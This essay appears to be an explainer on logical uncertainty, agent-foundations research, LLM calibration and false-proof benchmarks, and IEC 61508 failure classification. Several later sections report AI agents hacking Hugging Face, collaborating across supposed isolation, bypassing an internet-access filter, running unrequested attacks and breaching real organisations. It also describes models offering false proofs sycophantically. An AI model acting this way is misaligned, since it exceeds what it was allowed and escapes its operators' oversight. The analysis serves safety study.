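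Rohin Shah doubts that theories of this kind can be exact enough to help. As Rice and Manheim explain his objection, an inexact theory can guide work built directly on it, but not further work built on that. MIRI's theories would have to improve people's understanding of machine learning, and that understanding would then have to make advanced AI safer. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding, both would succeed about half the time.

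Logical induction is an example of how the first link could fail. A designer who wanted to apply its theorems to a trained network would have to show that the network approximates a logical inductor. The designer would also have to show that the approximation is close enough when it matters, even though the theorems describe only behavior in the limit.

A theory can also help less directly. Some researchers hope to design a practical method by analogy with an impractical one that has been proven safe. Deep Q-learning is a practical analogue of ordinary Q-learning, which provably learns the right values under certain conditions. When deep Q-learning overestimated values in Atari games, researchers already knew why, and that knowledge led to a partial remedy. For this they needed only a theory of that error, not a general theory of bounded reasoning.

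Better theories of reasoning also risk helping people build more powerful systems sooner. Rice and Manheim report that Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory since the field's early days, gave this as a reason for stopping his own research on it.

They conclude that the research is a top priority only if AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one suitable theory exists and would help. A critic who accepts the mathematics can therefore still reject that priority by showing that safety research on machine learning will be enough. This objection doesn't affect the case for incidental utility, but that case supports only a modest amount of research.

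### Whether networks need a special theory of uncertainty

Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, works in the field but disputes the argument. He set out his view while attending a University of Sydney programme on the mathematics of AI safety in November 2025. He considers theoretical work on agents essential because engineering methods have not proved robust even for current models, which users can still trick into breaking their rules. But he does not think a lack of theory about logical uncertainty is what holds AI safety back.

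Wyeth imagines a neuroscientist who watches a live recording of someone's brain and tries to predict what the person will say next. The recording is so detailed that she cannot run her best model on all of it in time, so she uses a summary of the data and a faster model, which makes her predictions somewhat worse. Wyeth claims that she is in much the same position as if her sensors had been too coarse to record the details. Her uncertainty is partly logical in the first case and empirical in the second, but she can treat both the same way.

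He thinks people are in a similar position with neural networks. They have all the weights but cannot work out what the weights imply, so they run tests and look for patterns, as psychologists and neuroscientists do. They have enough compute to run the network on any particular input, but they don't know which inputs it will receive, and that is ordinary empirical uncertainty.

The same applies to training. A person who has no time to read the training data does not know what the network will learn from it. Wyeth thinks she would be in almost the same practical position if she had read all of it but could not work out what the training procedure would do with it. Mathematical models of training could improve her predictions, but he regards building them as normal applied mathematics, which people can do without first having a philosophical account of logical uncertainty.

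This argument is convincing for behaviour that testers can sample. If a network gives a wrong answer to one question in fifty, they can measure that rate without a theory of what its weights imply. The argument is less convincing for failures too rare to sample. Testers can run the network on any input, but they don't know which of a trillion inputs to try, so they have to reason about the computation itself, as in low-probability estimation.

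Even there, progress has not depended on a general theory. The methods in use adapt ordinary statistics or approximate how values pass through a network's layers, and none uses logical induction. So the evidence suggests that designers need tools for reasoning about particular kinds of computation. Wyeth suspects the general problem is about as hard as the major unsolved problems in computational complexity, the study of how much work calculations require. He wants researchers to identify the parts that safety requires and leave the rest.

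He gives more weight to two other reasons for studying the subject. The first is that if an AI system should act as its user would after much longer thought, its goal depends on a calculation nobody has finished. The second is that the theory might show which computations people can safely delegate. He is sympathetic to both, but he thinks it is harder to make a system pursue any chosen goal than to work out what the goal should be.

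### What the success of deep learning refutes

AI systems have become highly capable without a theory of good bounded reasoning. In *What just happened?*, a history of alignment research, Richard Ngo (2026) recalls Christiano's idea of "prosaic AGI", which is AI with general, human-level abilities that developers build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks events have borne this idea out, because developers have come much closer to such a system without, in his view, making any fundamental discovery about intelligence.

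This shows that capable AI did not have to wait for the theory. Soares had never claimed that it did, and had said he would be less worried if that were true. The success of deep learning supports step 2 of Taylor's argument, since designers now produce powerful reasoning that they do not understand. Levine writes that engineers often cannot follow a system's thinking except by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while working on a problem. Newer models can increasingly reason without producing such text.

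Later experience also supports Dewey's doubt that the theory would apply to the first advanced systems. He reasoned that if MIRI's research were going to help with advanced AI, some early results should apply to current systems. In late 2025, nine years after logical induction was published, Wyeth wrote that work on the foundations of agency had not yet produced practical ideas for AI safety. Dewey's alternative was a better forecast of how developers would work, since they now train language models on human writing and human feedback. It is still unclear whether that approach makes very capable systems safe.

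The other steps of Taylor's argument remain open. No AI system has carried out a pivotal act, so step 1 is untested. Evidence on step 4 is mixed. Wyeth notes that language models seem to understand human values, but he points out that researchers always expected a superintelligent system to understand them, and the difficulty is making it care about them.

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Levine, hundreds of agents adopted this goal from another agent, and no human had given it to them. The attack shows that capable systems can take up dangerous goals their makers did not intend, but not that a theory of logical uncertainty would have stopped the agents. Dewey expected early failures to reveal whether such a theory was necessary, but this one is more relevant to how agents acquire goals and how people supervise them.

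Evidence could still settle whether safety depends on the theory. If a method based on the theory found a dangerous flaw that ordinary testing had missed, the case for the theory would be much stronger. If people kept very capable systems safe for years by other means, it would be hard to argue that the theory is necessary. A disaster alone would not settle the question, because it would show only that existing methods had failed.

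The evidence that designers need some understanding of how a capable system reasons is stronger than the evidence that they need a general theory of logical uncertainty. Soares's worry about opaque systems has become more pressing as those systems have grown more powerful. But a better account of how training produces goals might address that worry more directly, and MIRI never showed that such an account must begin by assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

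### MIRI's change of priorities

MIRI may at first have meant to apply the theory in an AI of its own. In the comments on *What just happened?*, one reader recalls a plan, stated around 2013, for a small team to build a self-improving AI. He believes, partly because of what a former employee said, that MIRI still had such a plan in 2016, but other readers dispute this. Ngo replies that the plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to work out the theory rather than spend money and computing power on systems nobody understood.

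MIRI had also begun to study machine learning by 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas, including how to specify the right objective and how to avoid harmful side effects when the objective is slightly wrong. MIRI continued its older programme too. After Garrabrant and his colleagues produced logical induction, Soares counted it as serious progress on two or perhaps three of MIRI's big open problems and said the institute's priorities were largely unchanged.

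MIRI made a larger change in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This was a judgement about the speed of AI development and does not imply that MIRI had come to think the theory unnecessary.

A small number of people in several places now continue this work, which is usually called *agent foundations*. The entries that the LessWrong forum files under that name include a 2025 paper on machine learning theory by Vanessa Kosoy, the proceedings of a research conference called ILIAD, a fellowship run by a group called Dovetail, and an essay on AIXI and safety that Wyeth published in March 2026. Only part of this research concerns logical uncertainty. Demski's work on trust between logical inductors continues MIRI's work most directly.

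These researchers disagree about what the work is for. Ngo hopes to use it to align neural networks that other people have built without understanding intelligence. When a critic objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, he answered that people could have said the same of motion before Newton, since a subject that nobody understands yet looks just like one that is messy by nature.

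*Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* argues that it is hard to see how experiments would be relevant, because researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Critics reply that the lack of testable predictions about real systems is a reason to doubt the idealised models. An early contributor to the theory of FairBot, commenting on Ngo's history, sees little connection between the field and the AI systems that companies are building. He calls the field "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy, and leaves others to decide whether it deserves funding.

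## Testing whether a current system knows what it has not worked out

The best AI systems can now do mathematics that very few people can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the research institute Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, most of them the work of an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

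Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others within about a day. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

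The 2016 reviewer's objection depends on whether the model could tell its sound proofs from its faulty ones, which these counts don't measure. If it had given the three withdrawn proofs a 50% chance of being right, a careful user would have checked them first. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and then selected which outputs to publish, so the number of manuscripts is not a success rate, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not an error rate either, since hardly anyone has had time to read the others. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI included the model's answers to those problems, outsiders could count how often the model admitted failure and how often it offered a false proof that OpenAI discarded.

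### What a machine-checked proof settles

If a result has a Lean proof, nobody has to rely on the model's confidence in its argument, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs. Four weeks later, mathematicians were still disputing one of the results, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) takes no side in the dispute, but argues that very few people can do the reading still needed after a computer has checked a proof.

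Formal proofs are also harder to produce than answers. MathArena, a testing platform run from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, asks models about results in recent research papers. MathArena's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 74% of these questions correctly when it only had to give a number, formula or similar answer. It produced a valid Lean proof for 17% of a separate set of 41 research statements.

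Many practical questions have no such proof. For unformalized mathematics and most decisions outside mathematics, people need other evidence of how far to trust the system.

### Measuring confidence

Suppose a system holds 100 claims at 90% confidence and 70 of them are true. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends this comparison to claims held at different levels of confidence. A tester sorts the claims into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each group, and averages the gaps:

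$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average confidence}_b-\text{share true}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$, and $n$ is the total. The example has only one group, so the ECE is 0.20.

ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) describes Laya, a model that outputs probabilities and had an ECE of 0.21. Its documentation read like a warning about overconfidence, but Laya was underconfident, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 77%. An underconfident system refers too many questions to people, which costs money but does not hide errors. To distinguish the two, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also uses a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is +20 points for the system above and −21 points for Laya.

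A low ECE can also come from an easy test. A system that is certain of every answer and right 98% of the time has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 2% it gets wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about this and also notes that ECE depends on how many groups the tester uses.

A system that is certain of everything scores poorly on a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Such a system scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while a system whose right answers always rank above its wrong ones scores 1. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a system that gives its right answers 99.9% confidence and its wrong ones 99.8% gets a perfect score even though it is dangerously overconfident.

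The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate right from wrong. It is the average squared difference between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

For the 100 claims held at 90%, the score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Lower is better. Giving every claim 50% would have produced the same score, and giving every claim 70%, the share that were true, would have produced 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between 90% and 70%.

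Because the Brier score squares errors, it barely changes when probabilities near certainty are slightly off. If a system assigns 99.99% probability to claims that are true 99.9% of the time, it underestimates its error rate tenfold, but this worsens its Brier score by less than one millionth. That error can still matter a great deal when a failure does thousands of times more harm than a success does good.

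The share of questions a system declines is just as easy to misread. Suppose a system can solve 60 of 100 problems and declines 40. If it declines exactly the 40 it can't solve, it makes no mistakes. If it declines 40 at random, it gets about 24 of the other 60 wrong, the same 40% error rate as if it had answered everything. A tester has to report abstention separately for problems the system can and can't solve.

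The natural measure for proofs is the share of claimed proofs that are false. If a system claims 50 proofs and ten are false, the rate is 20%. If it also proves 450 easy theorems, the rate falls to 2%, though the system is no more reliable on the hard problems. The rate also excludes problems for which the system claimed no proof, so a system can reach a rate of zero by attempting very little.

### Asking models to prove false statements

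A tester can check whether a model recognises the limits of its own reasoning by asking it to prove a false statement. No valid proof exists, so the tester knows that any proof the model offers is wrong without having to find the mistake.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests models on 504 false statements made by altering problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. One USA Mathematical Olympiad problem asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asked for a proof that it has none. A language model drafted the changes, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed them. GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested but offered proofs of 29% of the false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 offered proofs of 70%.

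They also gave the models the original, true problems. On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time if it had solved the original, and 47.7% of the time if it had not. The reviewer's safe system would be less confident where its reasoning fails, but GPT-5 was more than twice as likely to offer a false proof when it had failed to solve the original. The pattern was much weaker in some other models. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 42.4% of the false versions of problems it had solved and 43.2% of the others.

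*Beyond Benchmarks* describes a similar test that MathArena ran on recent research. The BrokenArXiv set has 87 statements, each altered so that it must be false if the original paper's result is true. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. The table compares the models' scores with their accuracy on questions about research results.

| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False statements it claimed to prove |
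|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.4% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 59.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 95.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.2% | 86.3% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 45.0% | 90.8% |

The researchers call the tendency to claim such proofs dangerous when people without the expertise to check them use the models for research.

Both tests measure more than self-knowledge, because a request to prove a statement implies that the statement is true, and a model may go along with the user even if it has reasons for doubt. Petrov and his colleagues call this sycophancy. A neutral question, such as "Is this true, and how sure are you?", might get better answers. But people who want a proof usually ask for one, so the failure matters in practice whatever its cause.

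A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on BrokenArXiv, so a tester also needs to know how well the model does on true statements. GPT-5.5 did not get its score by refusing everything, since it led all of MathArena's mathematical tests. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Other researchers ask a model directly how likely its answer is to be right. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solve a problem. Both models were badly calibrated on mathematics and logic, but much better calibrated on trivia. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became worse calibrated after reasoning, and its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47. It also became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

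A model may treat its own long argument as evidence for its answer, whereas a person who works through a problem usually learns something about whether she can solve it. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found signs of this. On questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned, deeper reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. The effect varied by model. Going from little reasoning to a lot raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

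More reasoning doesn't have to have this effect. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way to train models to estimate their confidence before and after thinking. After the training, thinking raised their confidence more on questions they got right than on those they got wrong. In one example, a model that answered wrongly lowered its confidence after looking at its own reasoning.

Some models have information about their errors that they do not report. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on proofs in a simple formal language that a program can check. Models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that they rejected when shown it alone. On a task that involved filling gaps in proofs, the models' stated confidence was also widely miscalibrated, and mostly too high. Arkoudas and Batzoglou concluded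 that simply accepting answers above a confidence threshold would be unreliable.

Researchers can also look for this information inside the network. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer to a mathematics problem was right, using the model's internal values just before it answered. On problems of a different kind from those used in training, the probe raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.89 and cut ECE from 0.27 to 0.08. In a version of the model already trained for better calibration, the probe still ranked answers better, but the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE after a statistical correction.

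So a system's stated confidence can leave out information about its own errors that other methods could extract. A designer could have a second process check each step separately, or combine a probe with the stated confidence. The designer would need to test either method on the kind of problem the system will face.

### Problems that have no answer

Abstention studies often use problems that nobody could solve. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) draws 1,000 from a collection of competition problems that earlier researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact, adding an impossible condition or removing the question. The model should reply "I don't know" and explain why. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*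 (2026) proposes a change in training to address this.

Noticing that a problem lacks necessary information is a different skill from noticing that one has failed to solve it. A model can tell from reading the question that a rectangle's area can't be calculated from its width alone. A question asking for the factors of a 600-digit number is clear and has an answer, so the model has to notice that it hasn't worked out the answer. A model could pass every test that removes necessary facts from problems and still invent the factors. Tests of abstention under logical uncertainty therefore need well-posed problems that the model cannot solve.

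Some evidence suggests that developers can teach models not to answer when they have not solved a problem. OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gave no answer to the sixth and last problem. Two of its developers told Scientific American why they saw this as a major step towards solving the problem of confident false answers. One problem in one competition shows that such a model can decline to answer, but not how often it does so when it should.

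### Why tests reward guessing

This overconfidence comes partly from how developers score their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and his colleagues compare a model that admits when it is unsure with an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, the model that admits uncertainty scores 60 and the guesser averages 70. The guesser also gives about 30 wrong answers, which earn the same zero as admitting uncertainty.

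Their proposed penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake would reverse the ranking. At t = 75%, each mistake costs three points, so the guesser's average falls to 70 − 90 = −20, while the honest model's stays at 60. (Their paper gives the penalty at 75% as two points, but their formula gives three.) Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score an admission of ignorance below an answer containing errors.

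They argue that separate tests for false answers can't fix this as long as developers compete on the main tests. Their argument explains why a model would learn to guess, but not why it would state high confidence in its guesses. A model could answer every question and honestly report 25% confidence in a guess without lowering its score. Such a model would be useful only to people who read the percentage before acting on the answer.

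### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. If a model systematically gave too much probability to the texts it favours, reducing those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct the error. Kalai and his colleagues use this argument to explain why models are often well calibrated after pretraining. They reproduce OpenAI's graphs showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. These graphs measure the calibration of the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, which does not guarantee that the model can state its confidence accurately in words.

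Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding only correct final answers, so a lucky solution gets the same reward as a solid one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked the effect of this training on Qwen3-8B. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98, and its confidence varied less from answer to answer. It became more accurate, but it was also too confident when it was wrong.

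Designers can change the reward. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$y-(q-y)^2.$$

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence q honestly, which gives it an average reward of p². Finding answers that are more likely to be right also raises its average reward.

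The choice of penalty matters. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also lowest for an honest q, the average reward for honesty is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer with a 34% chance of being right then scores about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, so the model does better by not trying. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty prevents this because it cannot exceed 1.

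On a toy task, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer almost every time and stated a confidence of zero. Its accuracy was 0%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.00, the best possible score. A model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. Anyone who judged the two models by calibration alone would choose the one trained with the logarithmic penalty.

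Reinforcement learning can therefore improve or harm calibration, depending on what it rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods for improving calibration made Qwen3-8B less accurate. A developer competing on accuracy has little reason to use a method that lowers it.

### Whether calibration comes with capability

Some evidence suggests that models become better calibrated as they become more capable, in which case developers might only have to wait. Among the ten models in the test by Petrov and colleagues, those that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false ones, with a correlation of −0.62. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), whose questions were not limited to mathematics, found that stated confidence had an average correlation with accuracy of 0.94 in five reasoning models and 0.48 in other models.

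A high correlation doesn't mean the figures are right, since a model whose confidence is always 20 points too high can have a correlation of 1. The figures were also coarse. Models without special training in reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61%. If a system only ever reports 95% or 100%, an operator can't determine from its reports whether it has reached a threshold of 99.9%.

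The exceptions are also large, so mathematical ability can't be the only reason these models differ on false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48.4% of the original competition problems and GPT-OSS-120B solved 47.4%, but DeepSeek offered proofs of twice as many false statements. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were almost equally accurate on MathArena's research questions, but Gemini claimed to prove 84% of the false statements and GPT-5.4 claimed to prove 62%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more research questions than Step 3.5 Flash but did worse on the false statements.

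Greater ability can make a model look better calibrated even when it is no better at identifying its mistakes. If a model is always 100% confident and its accuracy on a test rises from 60% to 98%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.02. On problems hard enough to bring its accuracy back to 60%, its ECE would be 0.40 again. Models' rapid progress in mathematics makes this a concern, because a model that solves nearly every problem on the standard tests will make most of its errors on problems that few people can check.

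The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on BrokenArXiv shows that a model can improve greatly on its predecessor. MathArena did not test what caused the improvement, which could be greater ability, training aimed at this very fault, or both. The experiments with different rewards suggest that what developers train for matters a great deal. Present evidence does not justify assuming that a new model is well calibrated because it is good at mathematics.

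### Whether reasoning errors have caused harm

False proofs have mostly wasted mathematicians' time, because mathematicians normally check a result before they build on it. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems. In the project's second round, the best system got six or seven of ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. After the first round, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models had together solved about eight problems. They had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", he told the magazine in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The models sometimes cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

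The most serious AI incidents of 2026 had a different cause. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' reasoning and messages in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had to get a long series of technical judgements right to carry out the attack, and their failure was to enter systems without permission.

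Other incidents look similar. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). AISI tested Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These figures count only completed attacks, so part of the difference may reflect Astra's greater skill rather than a greater readiness to attack.

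An incident at Anthropic is harder to classify. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A model in such a test might mistakenly believe that a real company's computers are part of the exercise, and overconfidence would make that mistake more dangerous. But the model would be wrong about who owned the computers, a fact it had not observed and that better mathematical reasoning would not reveal.

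Some of these failures could still count as errors about what known rules imply, because the agent has its instructions and must work out whether they permit an action that nobody mentioned. If it gave a 30% probability to "my operators would forbid this" and asked before acting, it would avoid many such incidents. But good calibration is not enough, because the agent also has to care about the answer. It could be 99% sure, correctly, that its operators would object and still go ahead.

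The incidents are therefore much better evidence about goals, permissions and supervision than about logical uncertainty. They do not show that harmful miscalculation is rare. The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three breaches and the escape from OpenAI's filter make five cases, none of them clearly a failure of calculation. Even if these were a random and independent sample, up to about 45% of all serious incidents could be failures of calculation, at 95% confidence. They are neither random nor independent, since three came from one company's tests and most happened while developers were testing hacking skills.

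A break-in also has a victim who can trace it. If a water main burst because a controller had wrongly concluded that a valve schedule was safe, the engineers might record a burst pipe or a software fault. To recognise an overconfident calculation, they would need to know the probability of failure the controller had assigned before it acted and the evidence it had at the time.

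## Deciding whether a reasoning gap is a risk or only unhelpful

A reviewer can judge a reasoning gap before a system goes into use by asking seven questions in order:

1. Which calculation is missing, and who relies on the answer? If nobody acts on it, the gap can do no harm.
2. When the system can't finish the calculation, does it abstain, fall back on a simpler method or guess? If it abstains or falls back, and that is harmless in the circumstances, the gap is only unhelpful.
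3. If it guesses, will a person or a program catch a wrong answer before anyone acts on it? A reliable check turns most wrong answers into delays.
4. Does anything select for the error, such as a search through many plans, an attacker or the system's own training? If so, errors will be more common in use than in a random test.
5. Can people undo the act by the time they notice the mistake? If they can't, and nothing catches the error first, the gap is a risk.
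6. Do many copies of the system share the error?
7. Would more capability close the gap or only raise the stakes? The verdict may not survive the next upgrade.

If nobody knows the answer to a question, the reviewer should assume the worse one until somebody finds out.

A rare error in rating plans can become common among the plans a planner selects. Suppose a planner badly overrates one plan in 1,000. If it considers a single plan, there is a 0.1% chance that the plan is overrated. If it compares 1,000 plans and overrated plans always look best, it picks an overrated plan 63% of the time.

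Shared errors make it more likely that many systems fail at once. Suppose 500 companies run the same agent, and a certain calculation has a 1% chance of making it delete something vital. If the errors are independent, about five companies are harmed. If every copy gets the same result, no company is harmed 99% of the time, and all 500 are harmed 1% of the time. The average is five in both cases, but a repair service that can help five companies may not be able to help 500.

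### How IEC 61508 sorts failures

Much of this procedure adapts what safety engineers already do. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when pipeline pressure gets too high. Engineers who use it first define a safe state. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter from Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, describes this as a state in which the undesired event cannot occur.

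The pipeline's safe state is a closed valve. A pressure sensor stuck at a high reading closes the valve unnecessarily, which stops production but hurts nobody, so this is a safe failure. A sensor stuck at a normal reading leaves the valve open even if the pressure rises, which is a dangerous failure. If an automatic self-test detects the stuck sensor and raises an alarm, the failure is dangerous but detected. Otherwise it stays hidden until somebody runs a full test or the pressure rises.

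The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either safe or detected. Write $\lambda_S$ for the rate of safe failures, $\lambda_{DD}$ for dangerous detected ones and $\lambda_{DU}$ for dangerous undetected ones:

$$\mathrm{SFF}=\frac{\lambda_S+\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_S+\lambda_{DD}+\lambda_{DU}}$$

Of 100 failures, if 70 are safe, 20 are dangerous but detected and 10 are dangerous and undetected, the fraction is (70 + 20)/100, or 90%. The water network's controller might produce the same figures on 100 calculations that it can't finish:

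| What happens | Number | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The controller reports no answer and keeps a safe old schedule | 70 | Safe |
| It gives a wrong answer, but a pressure check rejects it before the valves move | 20 | Dangerous, detected |
| It gives a wrong answer and moves the valves | 10 | Dangerous, undetected |

Engineers use the safe failure fraction to decide how much backup equipment a system needs. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. A complex component with no backup can qualify for level 2 if its safe failure fraction is 90%, but only for level 1 if it is 89%. Engineers must separately show that the safety function meets the level's limit on failures, which at level 2 is between 0.1% and 1% of the times the function is needed, if it is rarely needed. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, explain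 that rules based on the safe failure fraction exist to stop engineers from choosing hardware based only on calculated probabilities.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, give two interpretations of the fraction, one of which is the probability that a failure is "safe" once it has occurred. The fraction therefore does not measure how often a system fails. A controller with 10,000 failures a year and one with 100 can both score 90%, but the first has 1,000 dangerous undetected failures a year and the second has ten.

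A designer could raise the fraction without making anything safer. Adding parts that fail harmlessly 100 times would raise it from 90% to 95%, but the same ten dangerous undetected failures would remain. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, an engineer's account of the definitions, explains that the 2010 edition created a separate category for failures with no effect on the safety function to prevent this. An AI developer could inflate the figure the same way by adding thousands of impossible questions to which the system harmlessly replies "I don't know".

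The direction of an error matters more than its size. Analog Devices gives the example of a toxic gas sensor with a rated accuracy of plus or minus 2%. If a stuck bit makes the sensor underestimate the gas concentration by 1%, the error is within the rating, but the alarm is less likely to sound when it should. Analog Devices says this failure can fairly be called dangerous. A 1% overestimate could count as a safe failure because it makes the alarm more likely to sound.

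### Why reasoning errors differ from broken parts

Failure rates work best for parts that break at random. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and engineers test it every year. The chance that it is faulty grows from zero just after a test to about 1% just before the next, so on average it is faulty 0.5% of the time. Testing it twice a year would halve that.

A reasoning flaw is usually present from the start, and repeating the same tests won't reveal it. IEC 61508 classifies such failures as systematic, meaning that a definite cause produces them and only a change to the design or procedures removes them. Its requirements for these failures mainly cover how people design, produce and test the system. A reviewer can sort failures into safe, detected and undetected, as the standard does, without treating the resulting percentage as a safety certificate.

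Duplication also helps less when the copies make the same mistakes. If three independent sensors are each wrong 1% of the time and the system follows the majority, it is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If three copies of an AI model are each wrong 1% of the time and always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time. *Concepts and Requirements* describes a software version of this safeguard, in which separate teams write routines for the same task and the system compares the outputs.

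Some wrong calculations are easier for a safeguard to detect than others. Finding the factors of a 600-digit number may be infeasible, but if a system claims to have found them, an ordinary program can check the answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. If the controller claims that a week-long simulation would show a valve schedule to be safe, there may be no quick check. A reviewer should therefore ask how hard the answer is to check as well as how hard it is to find.

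### Systems that work as designed but are not capable enough

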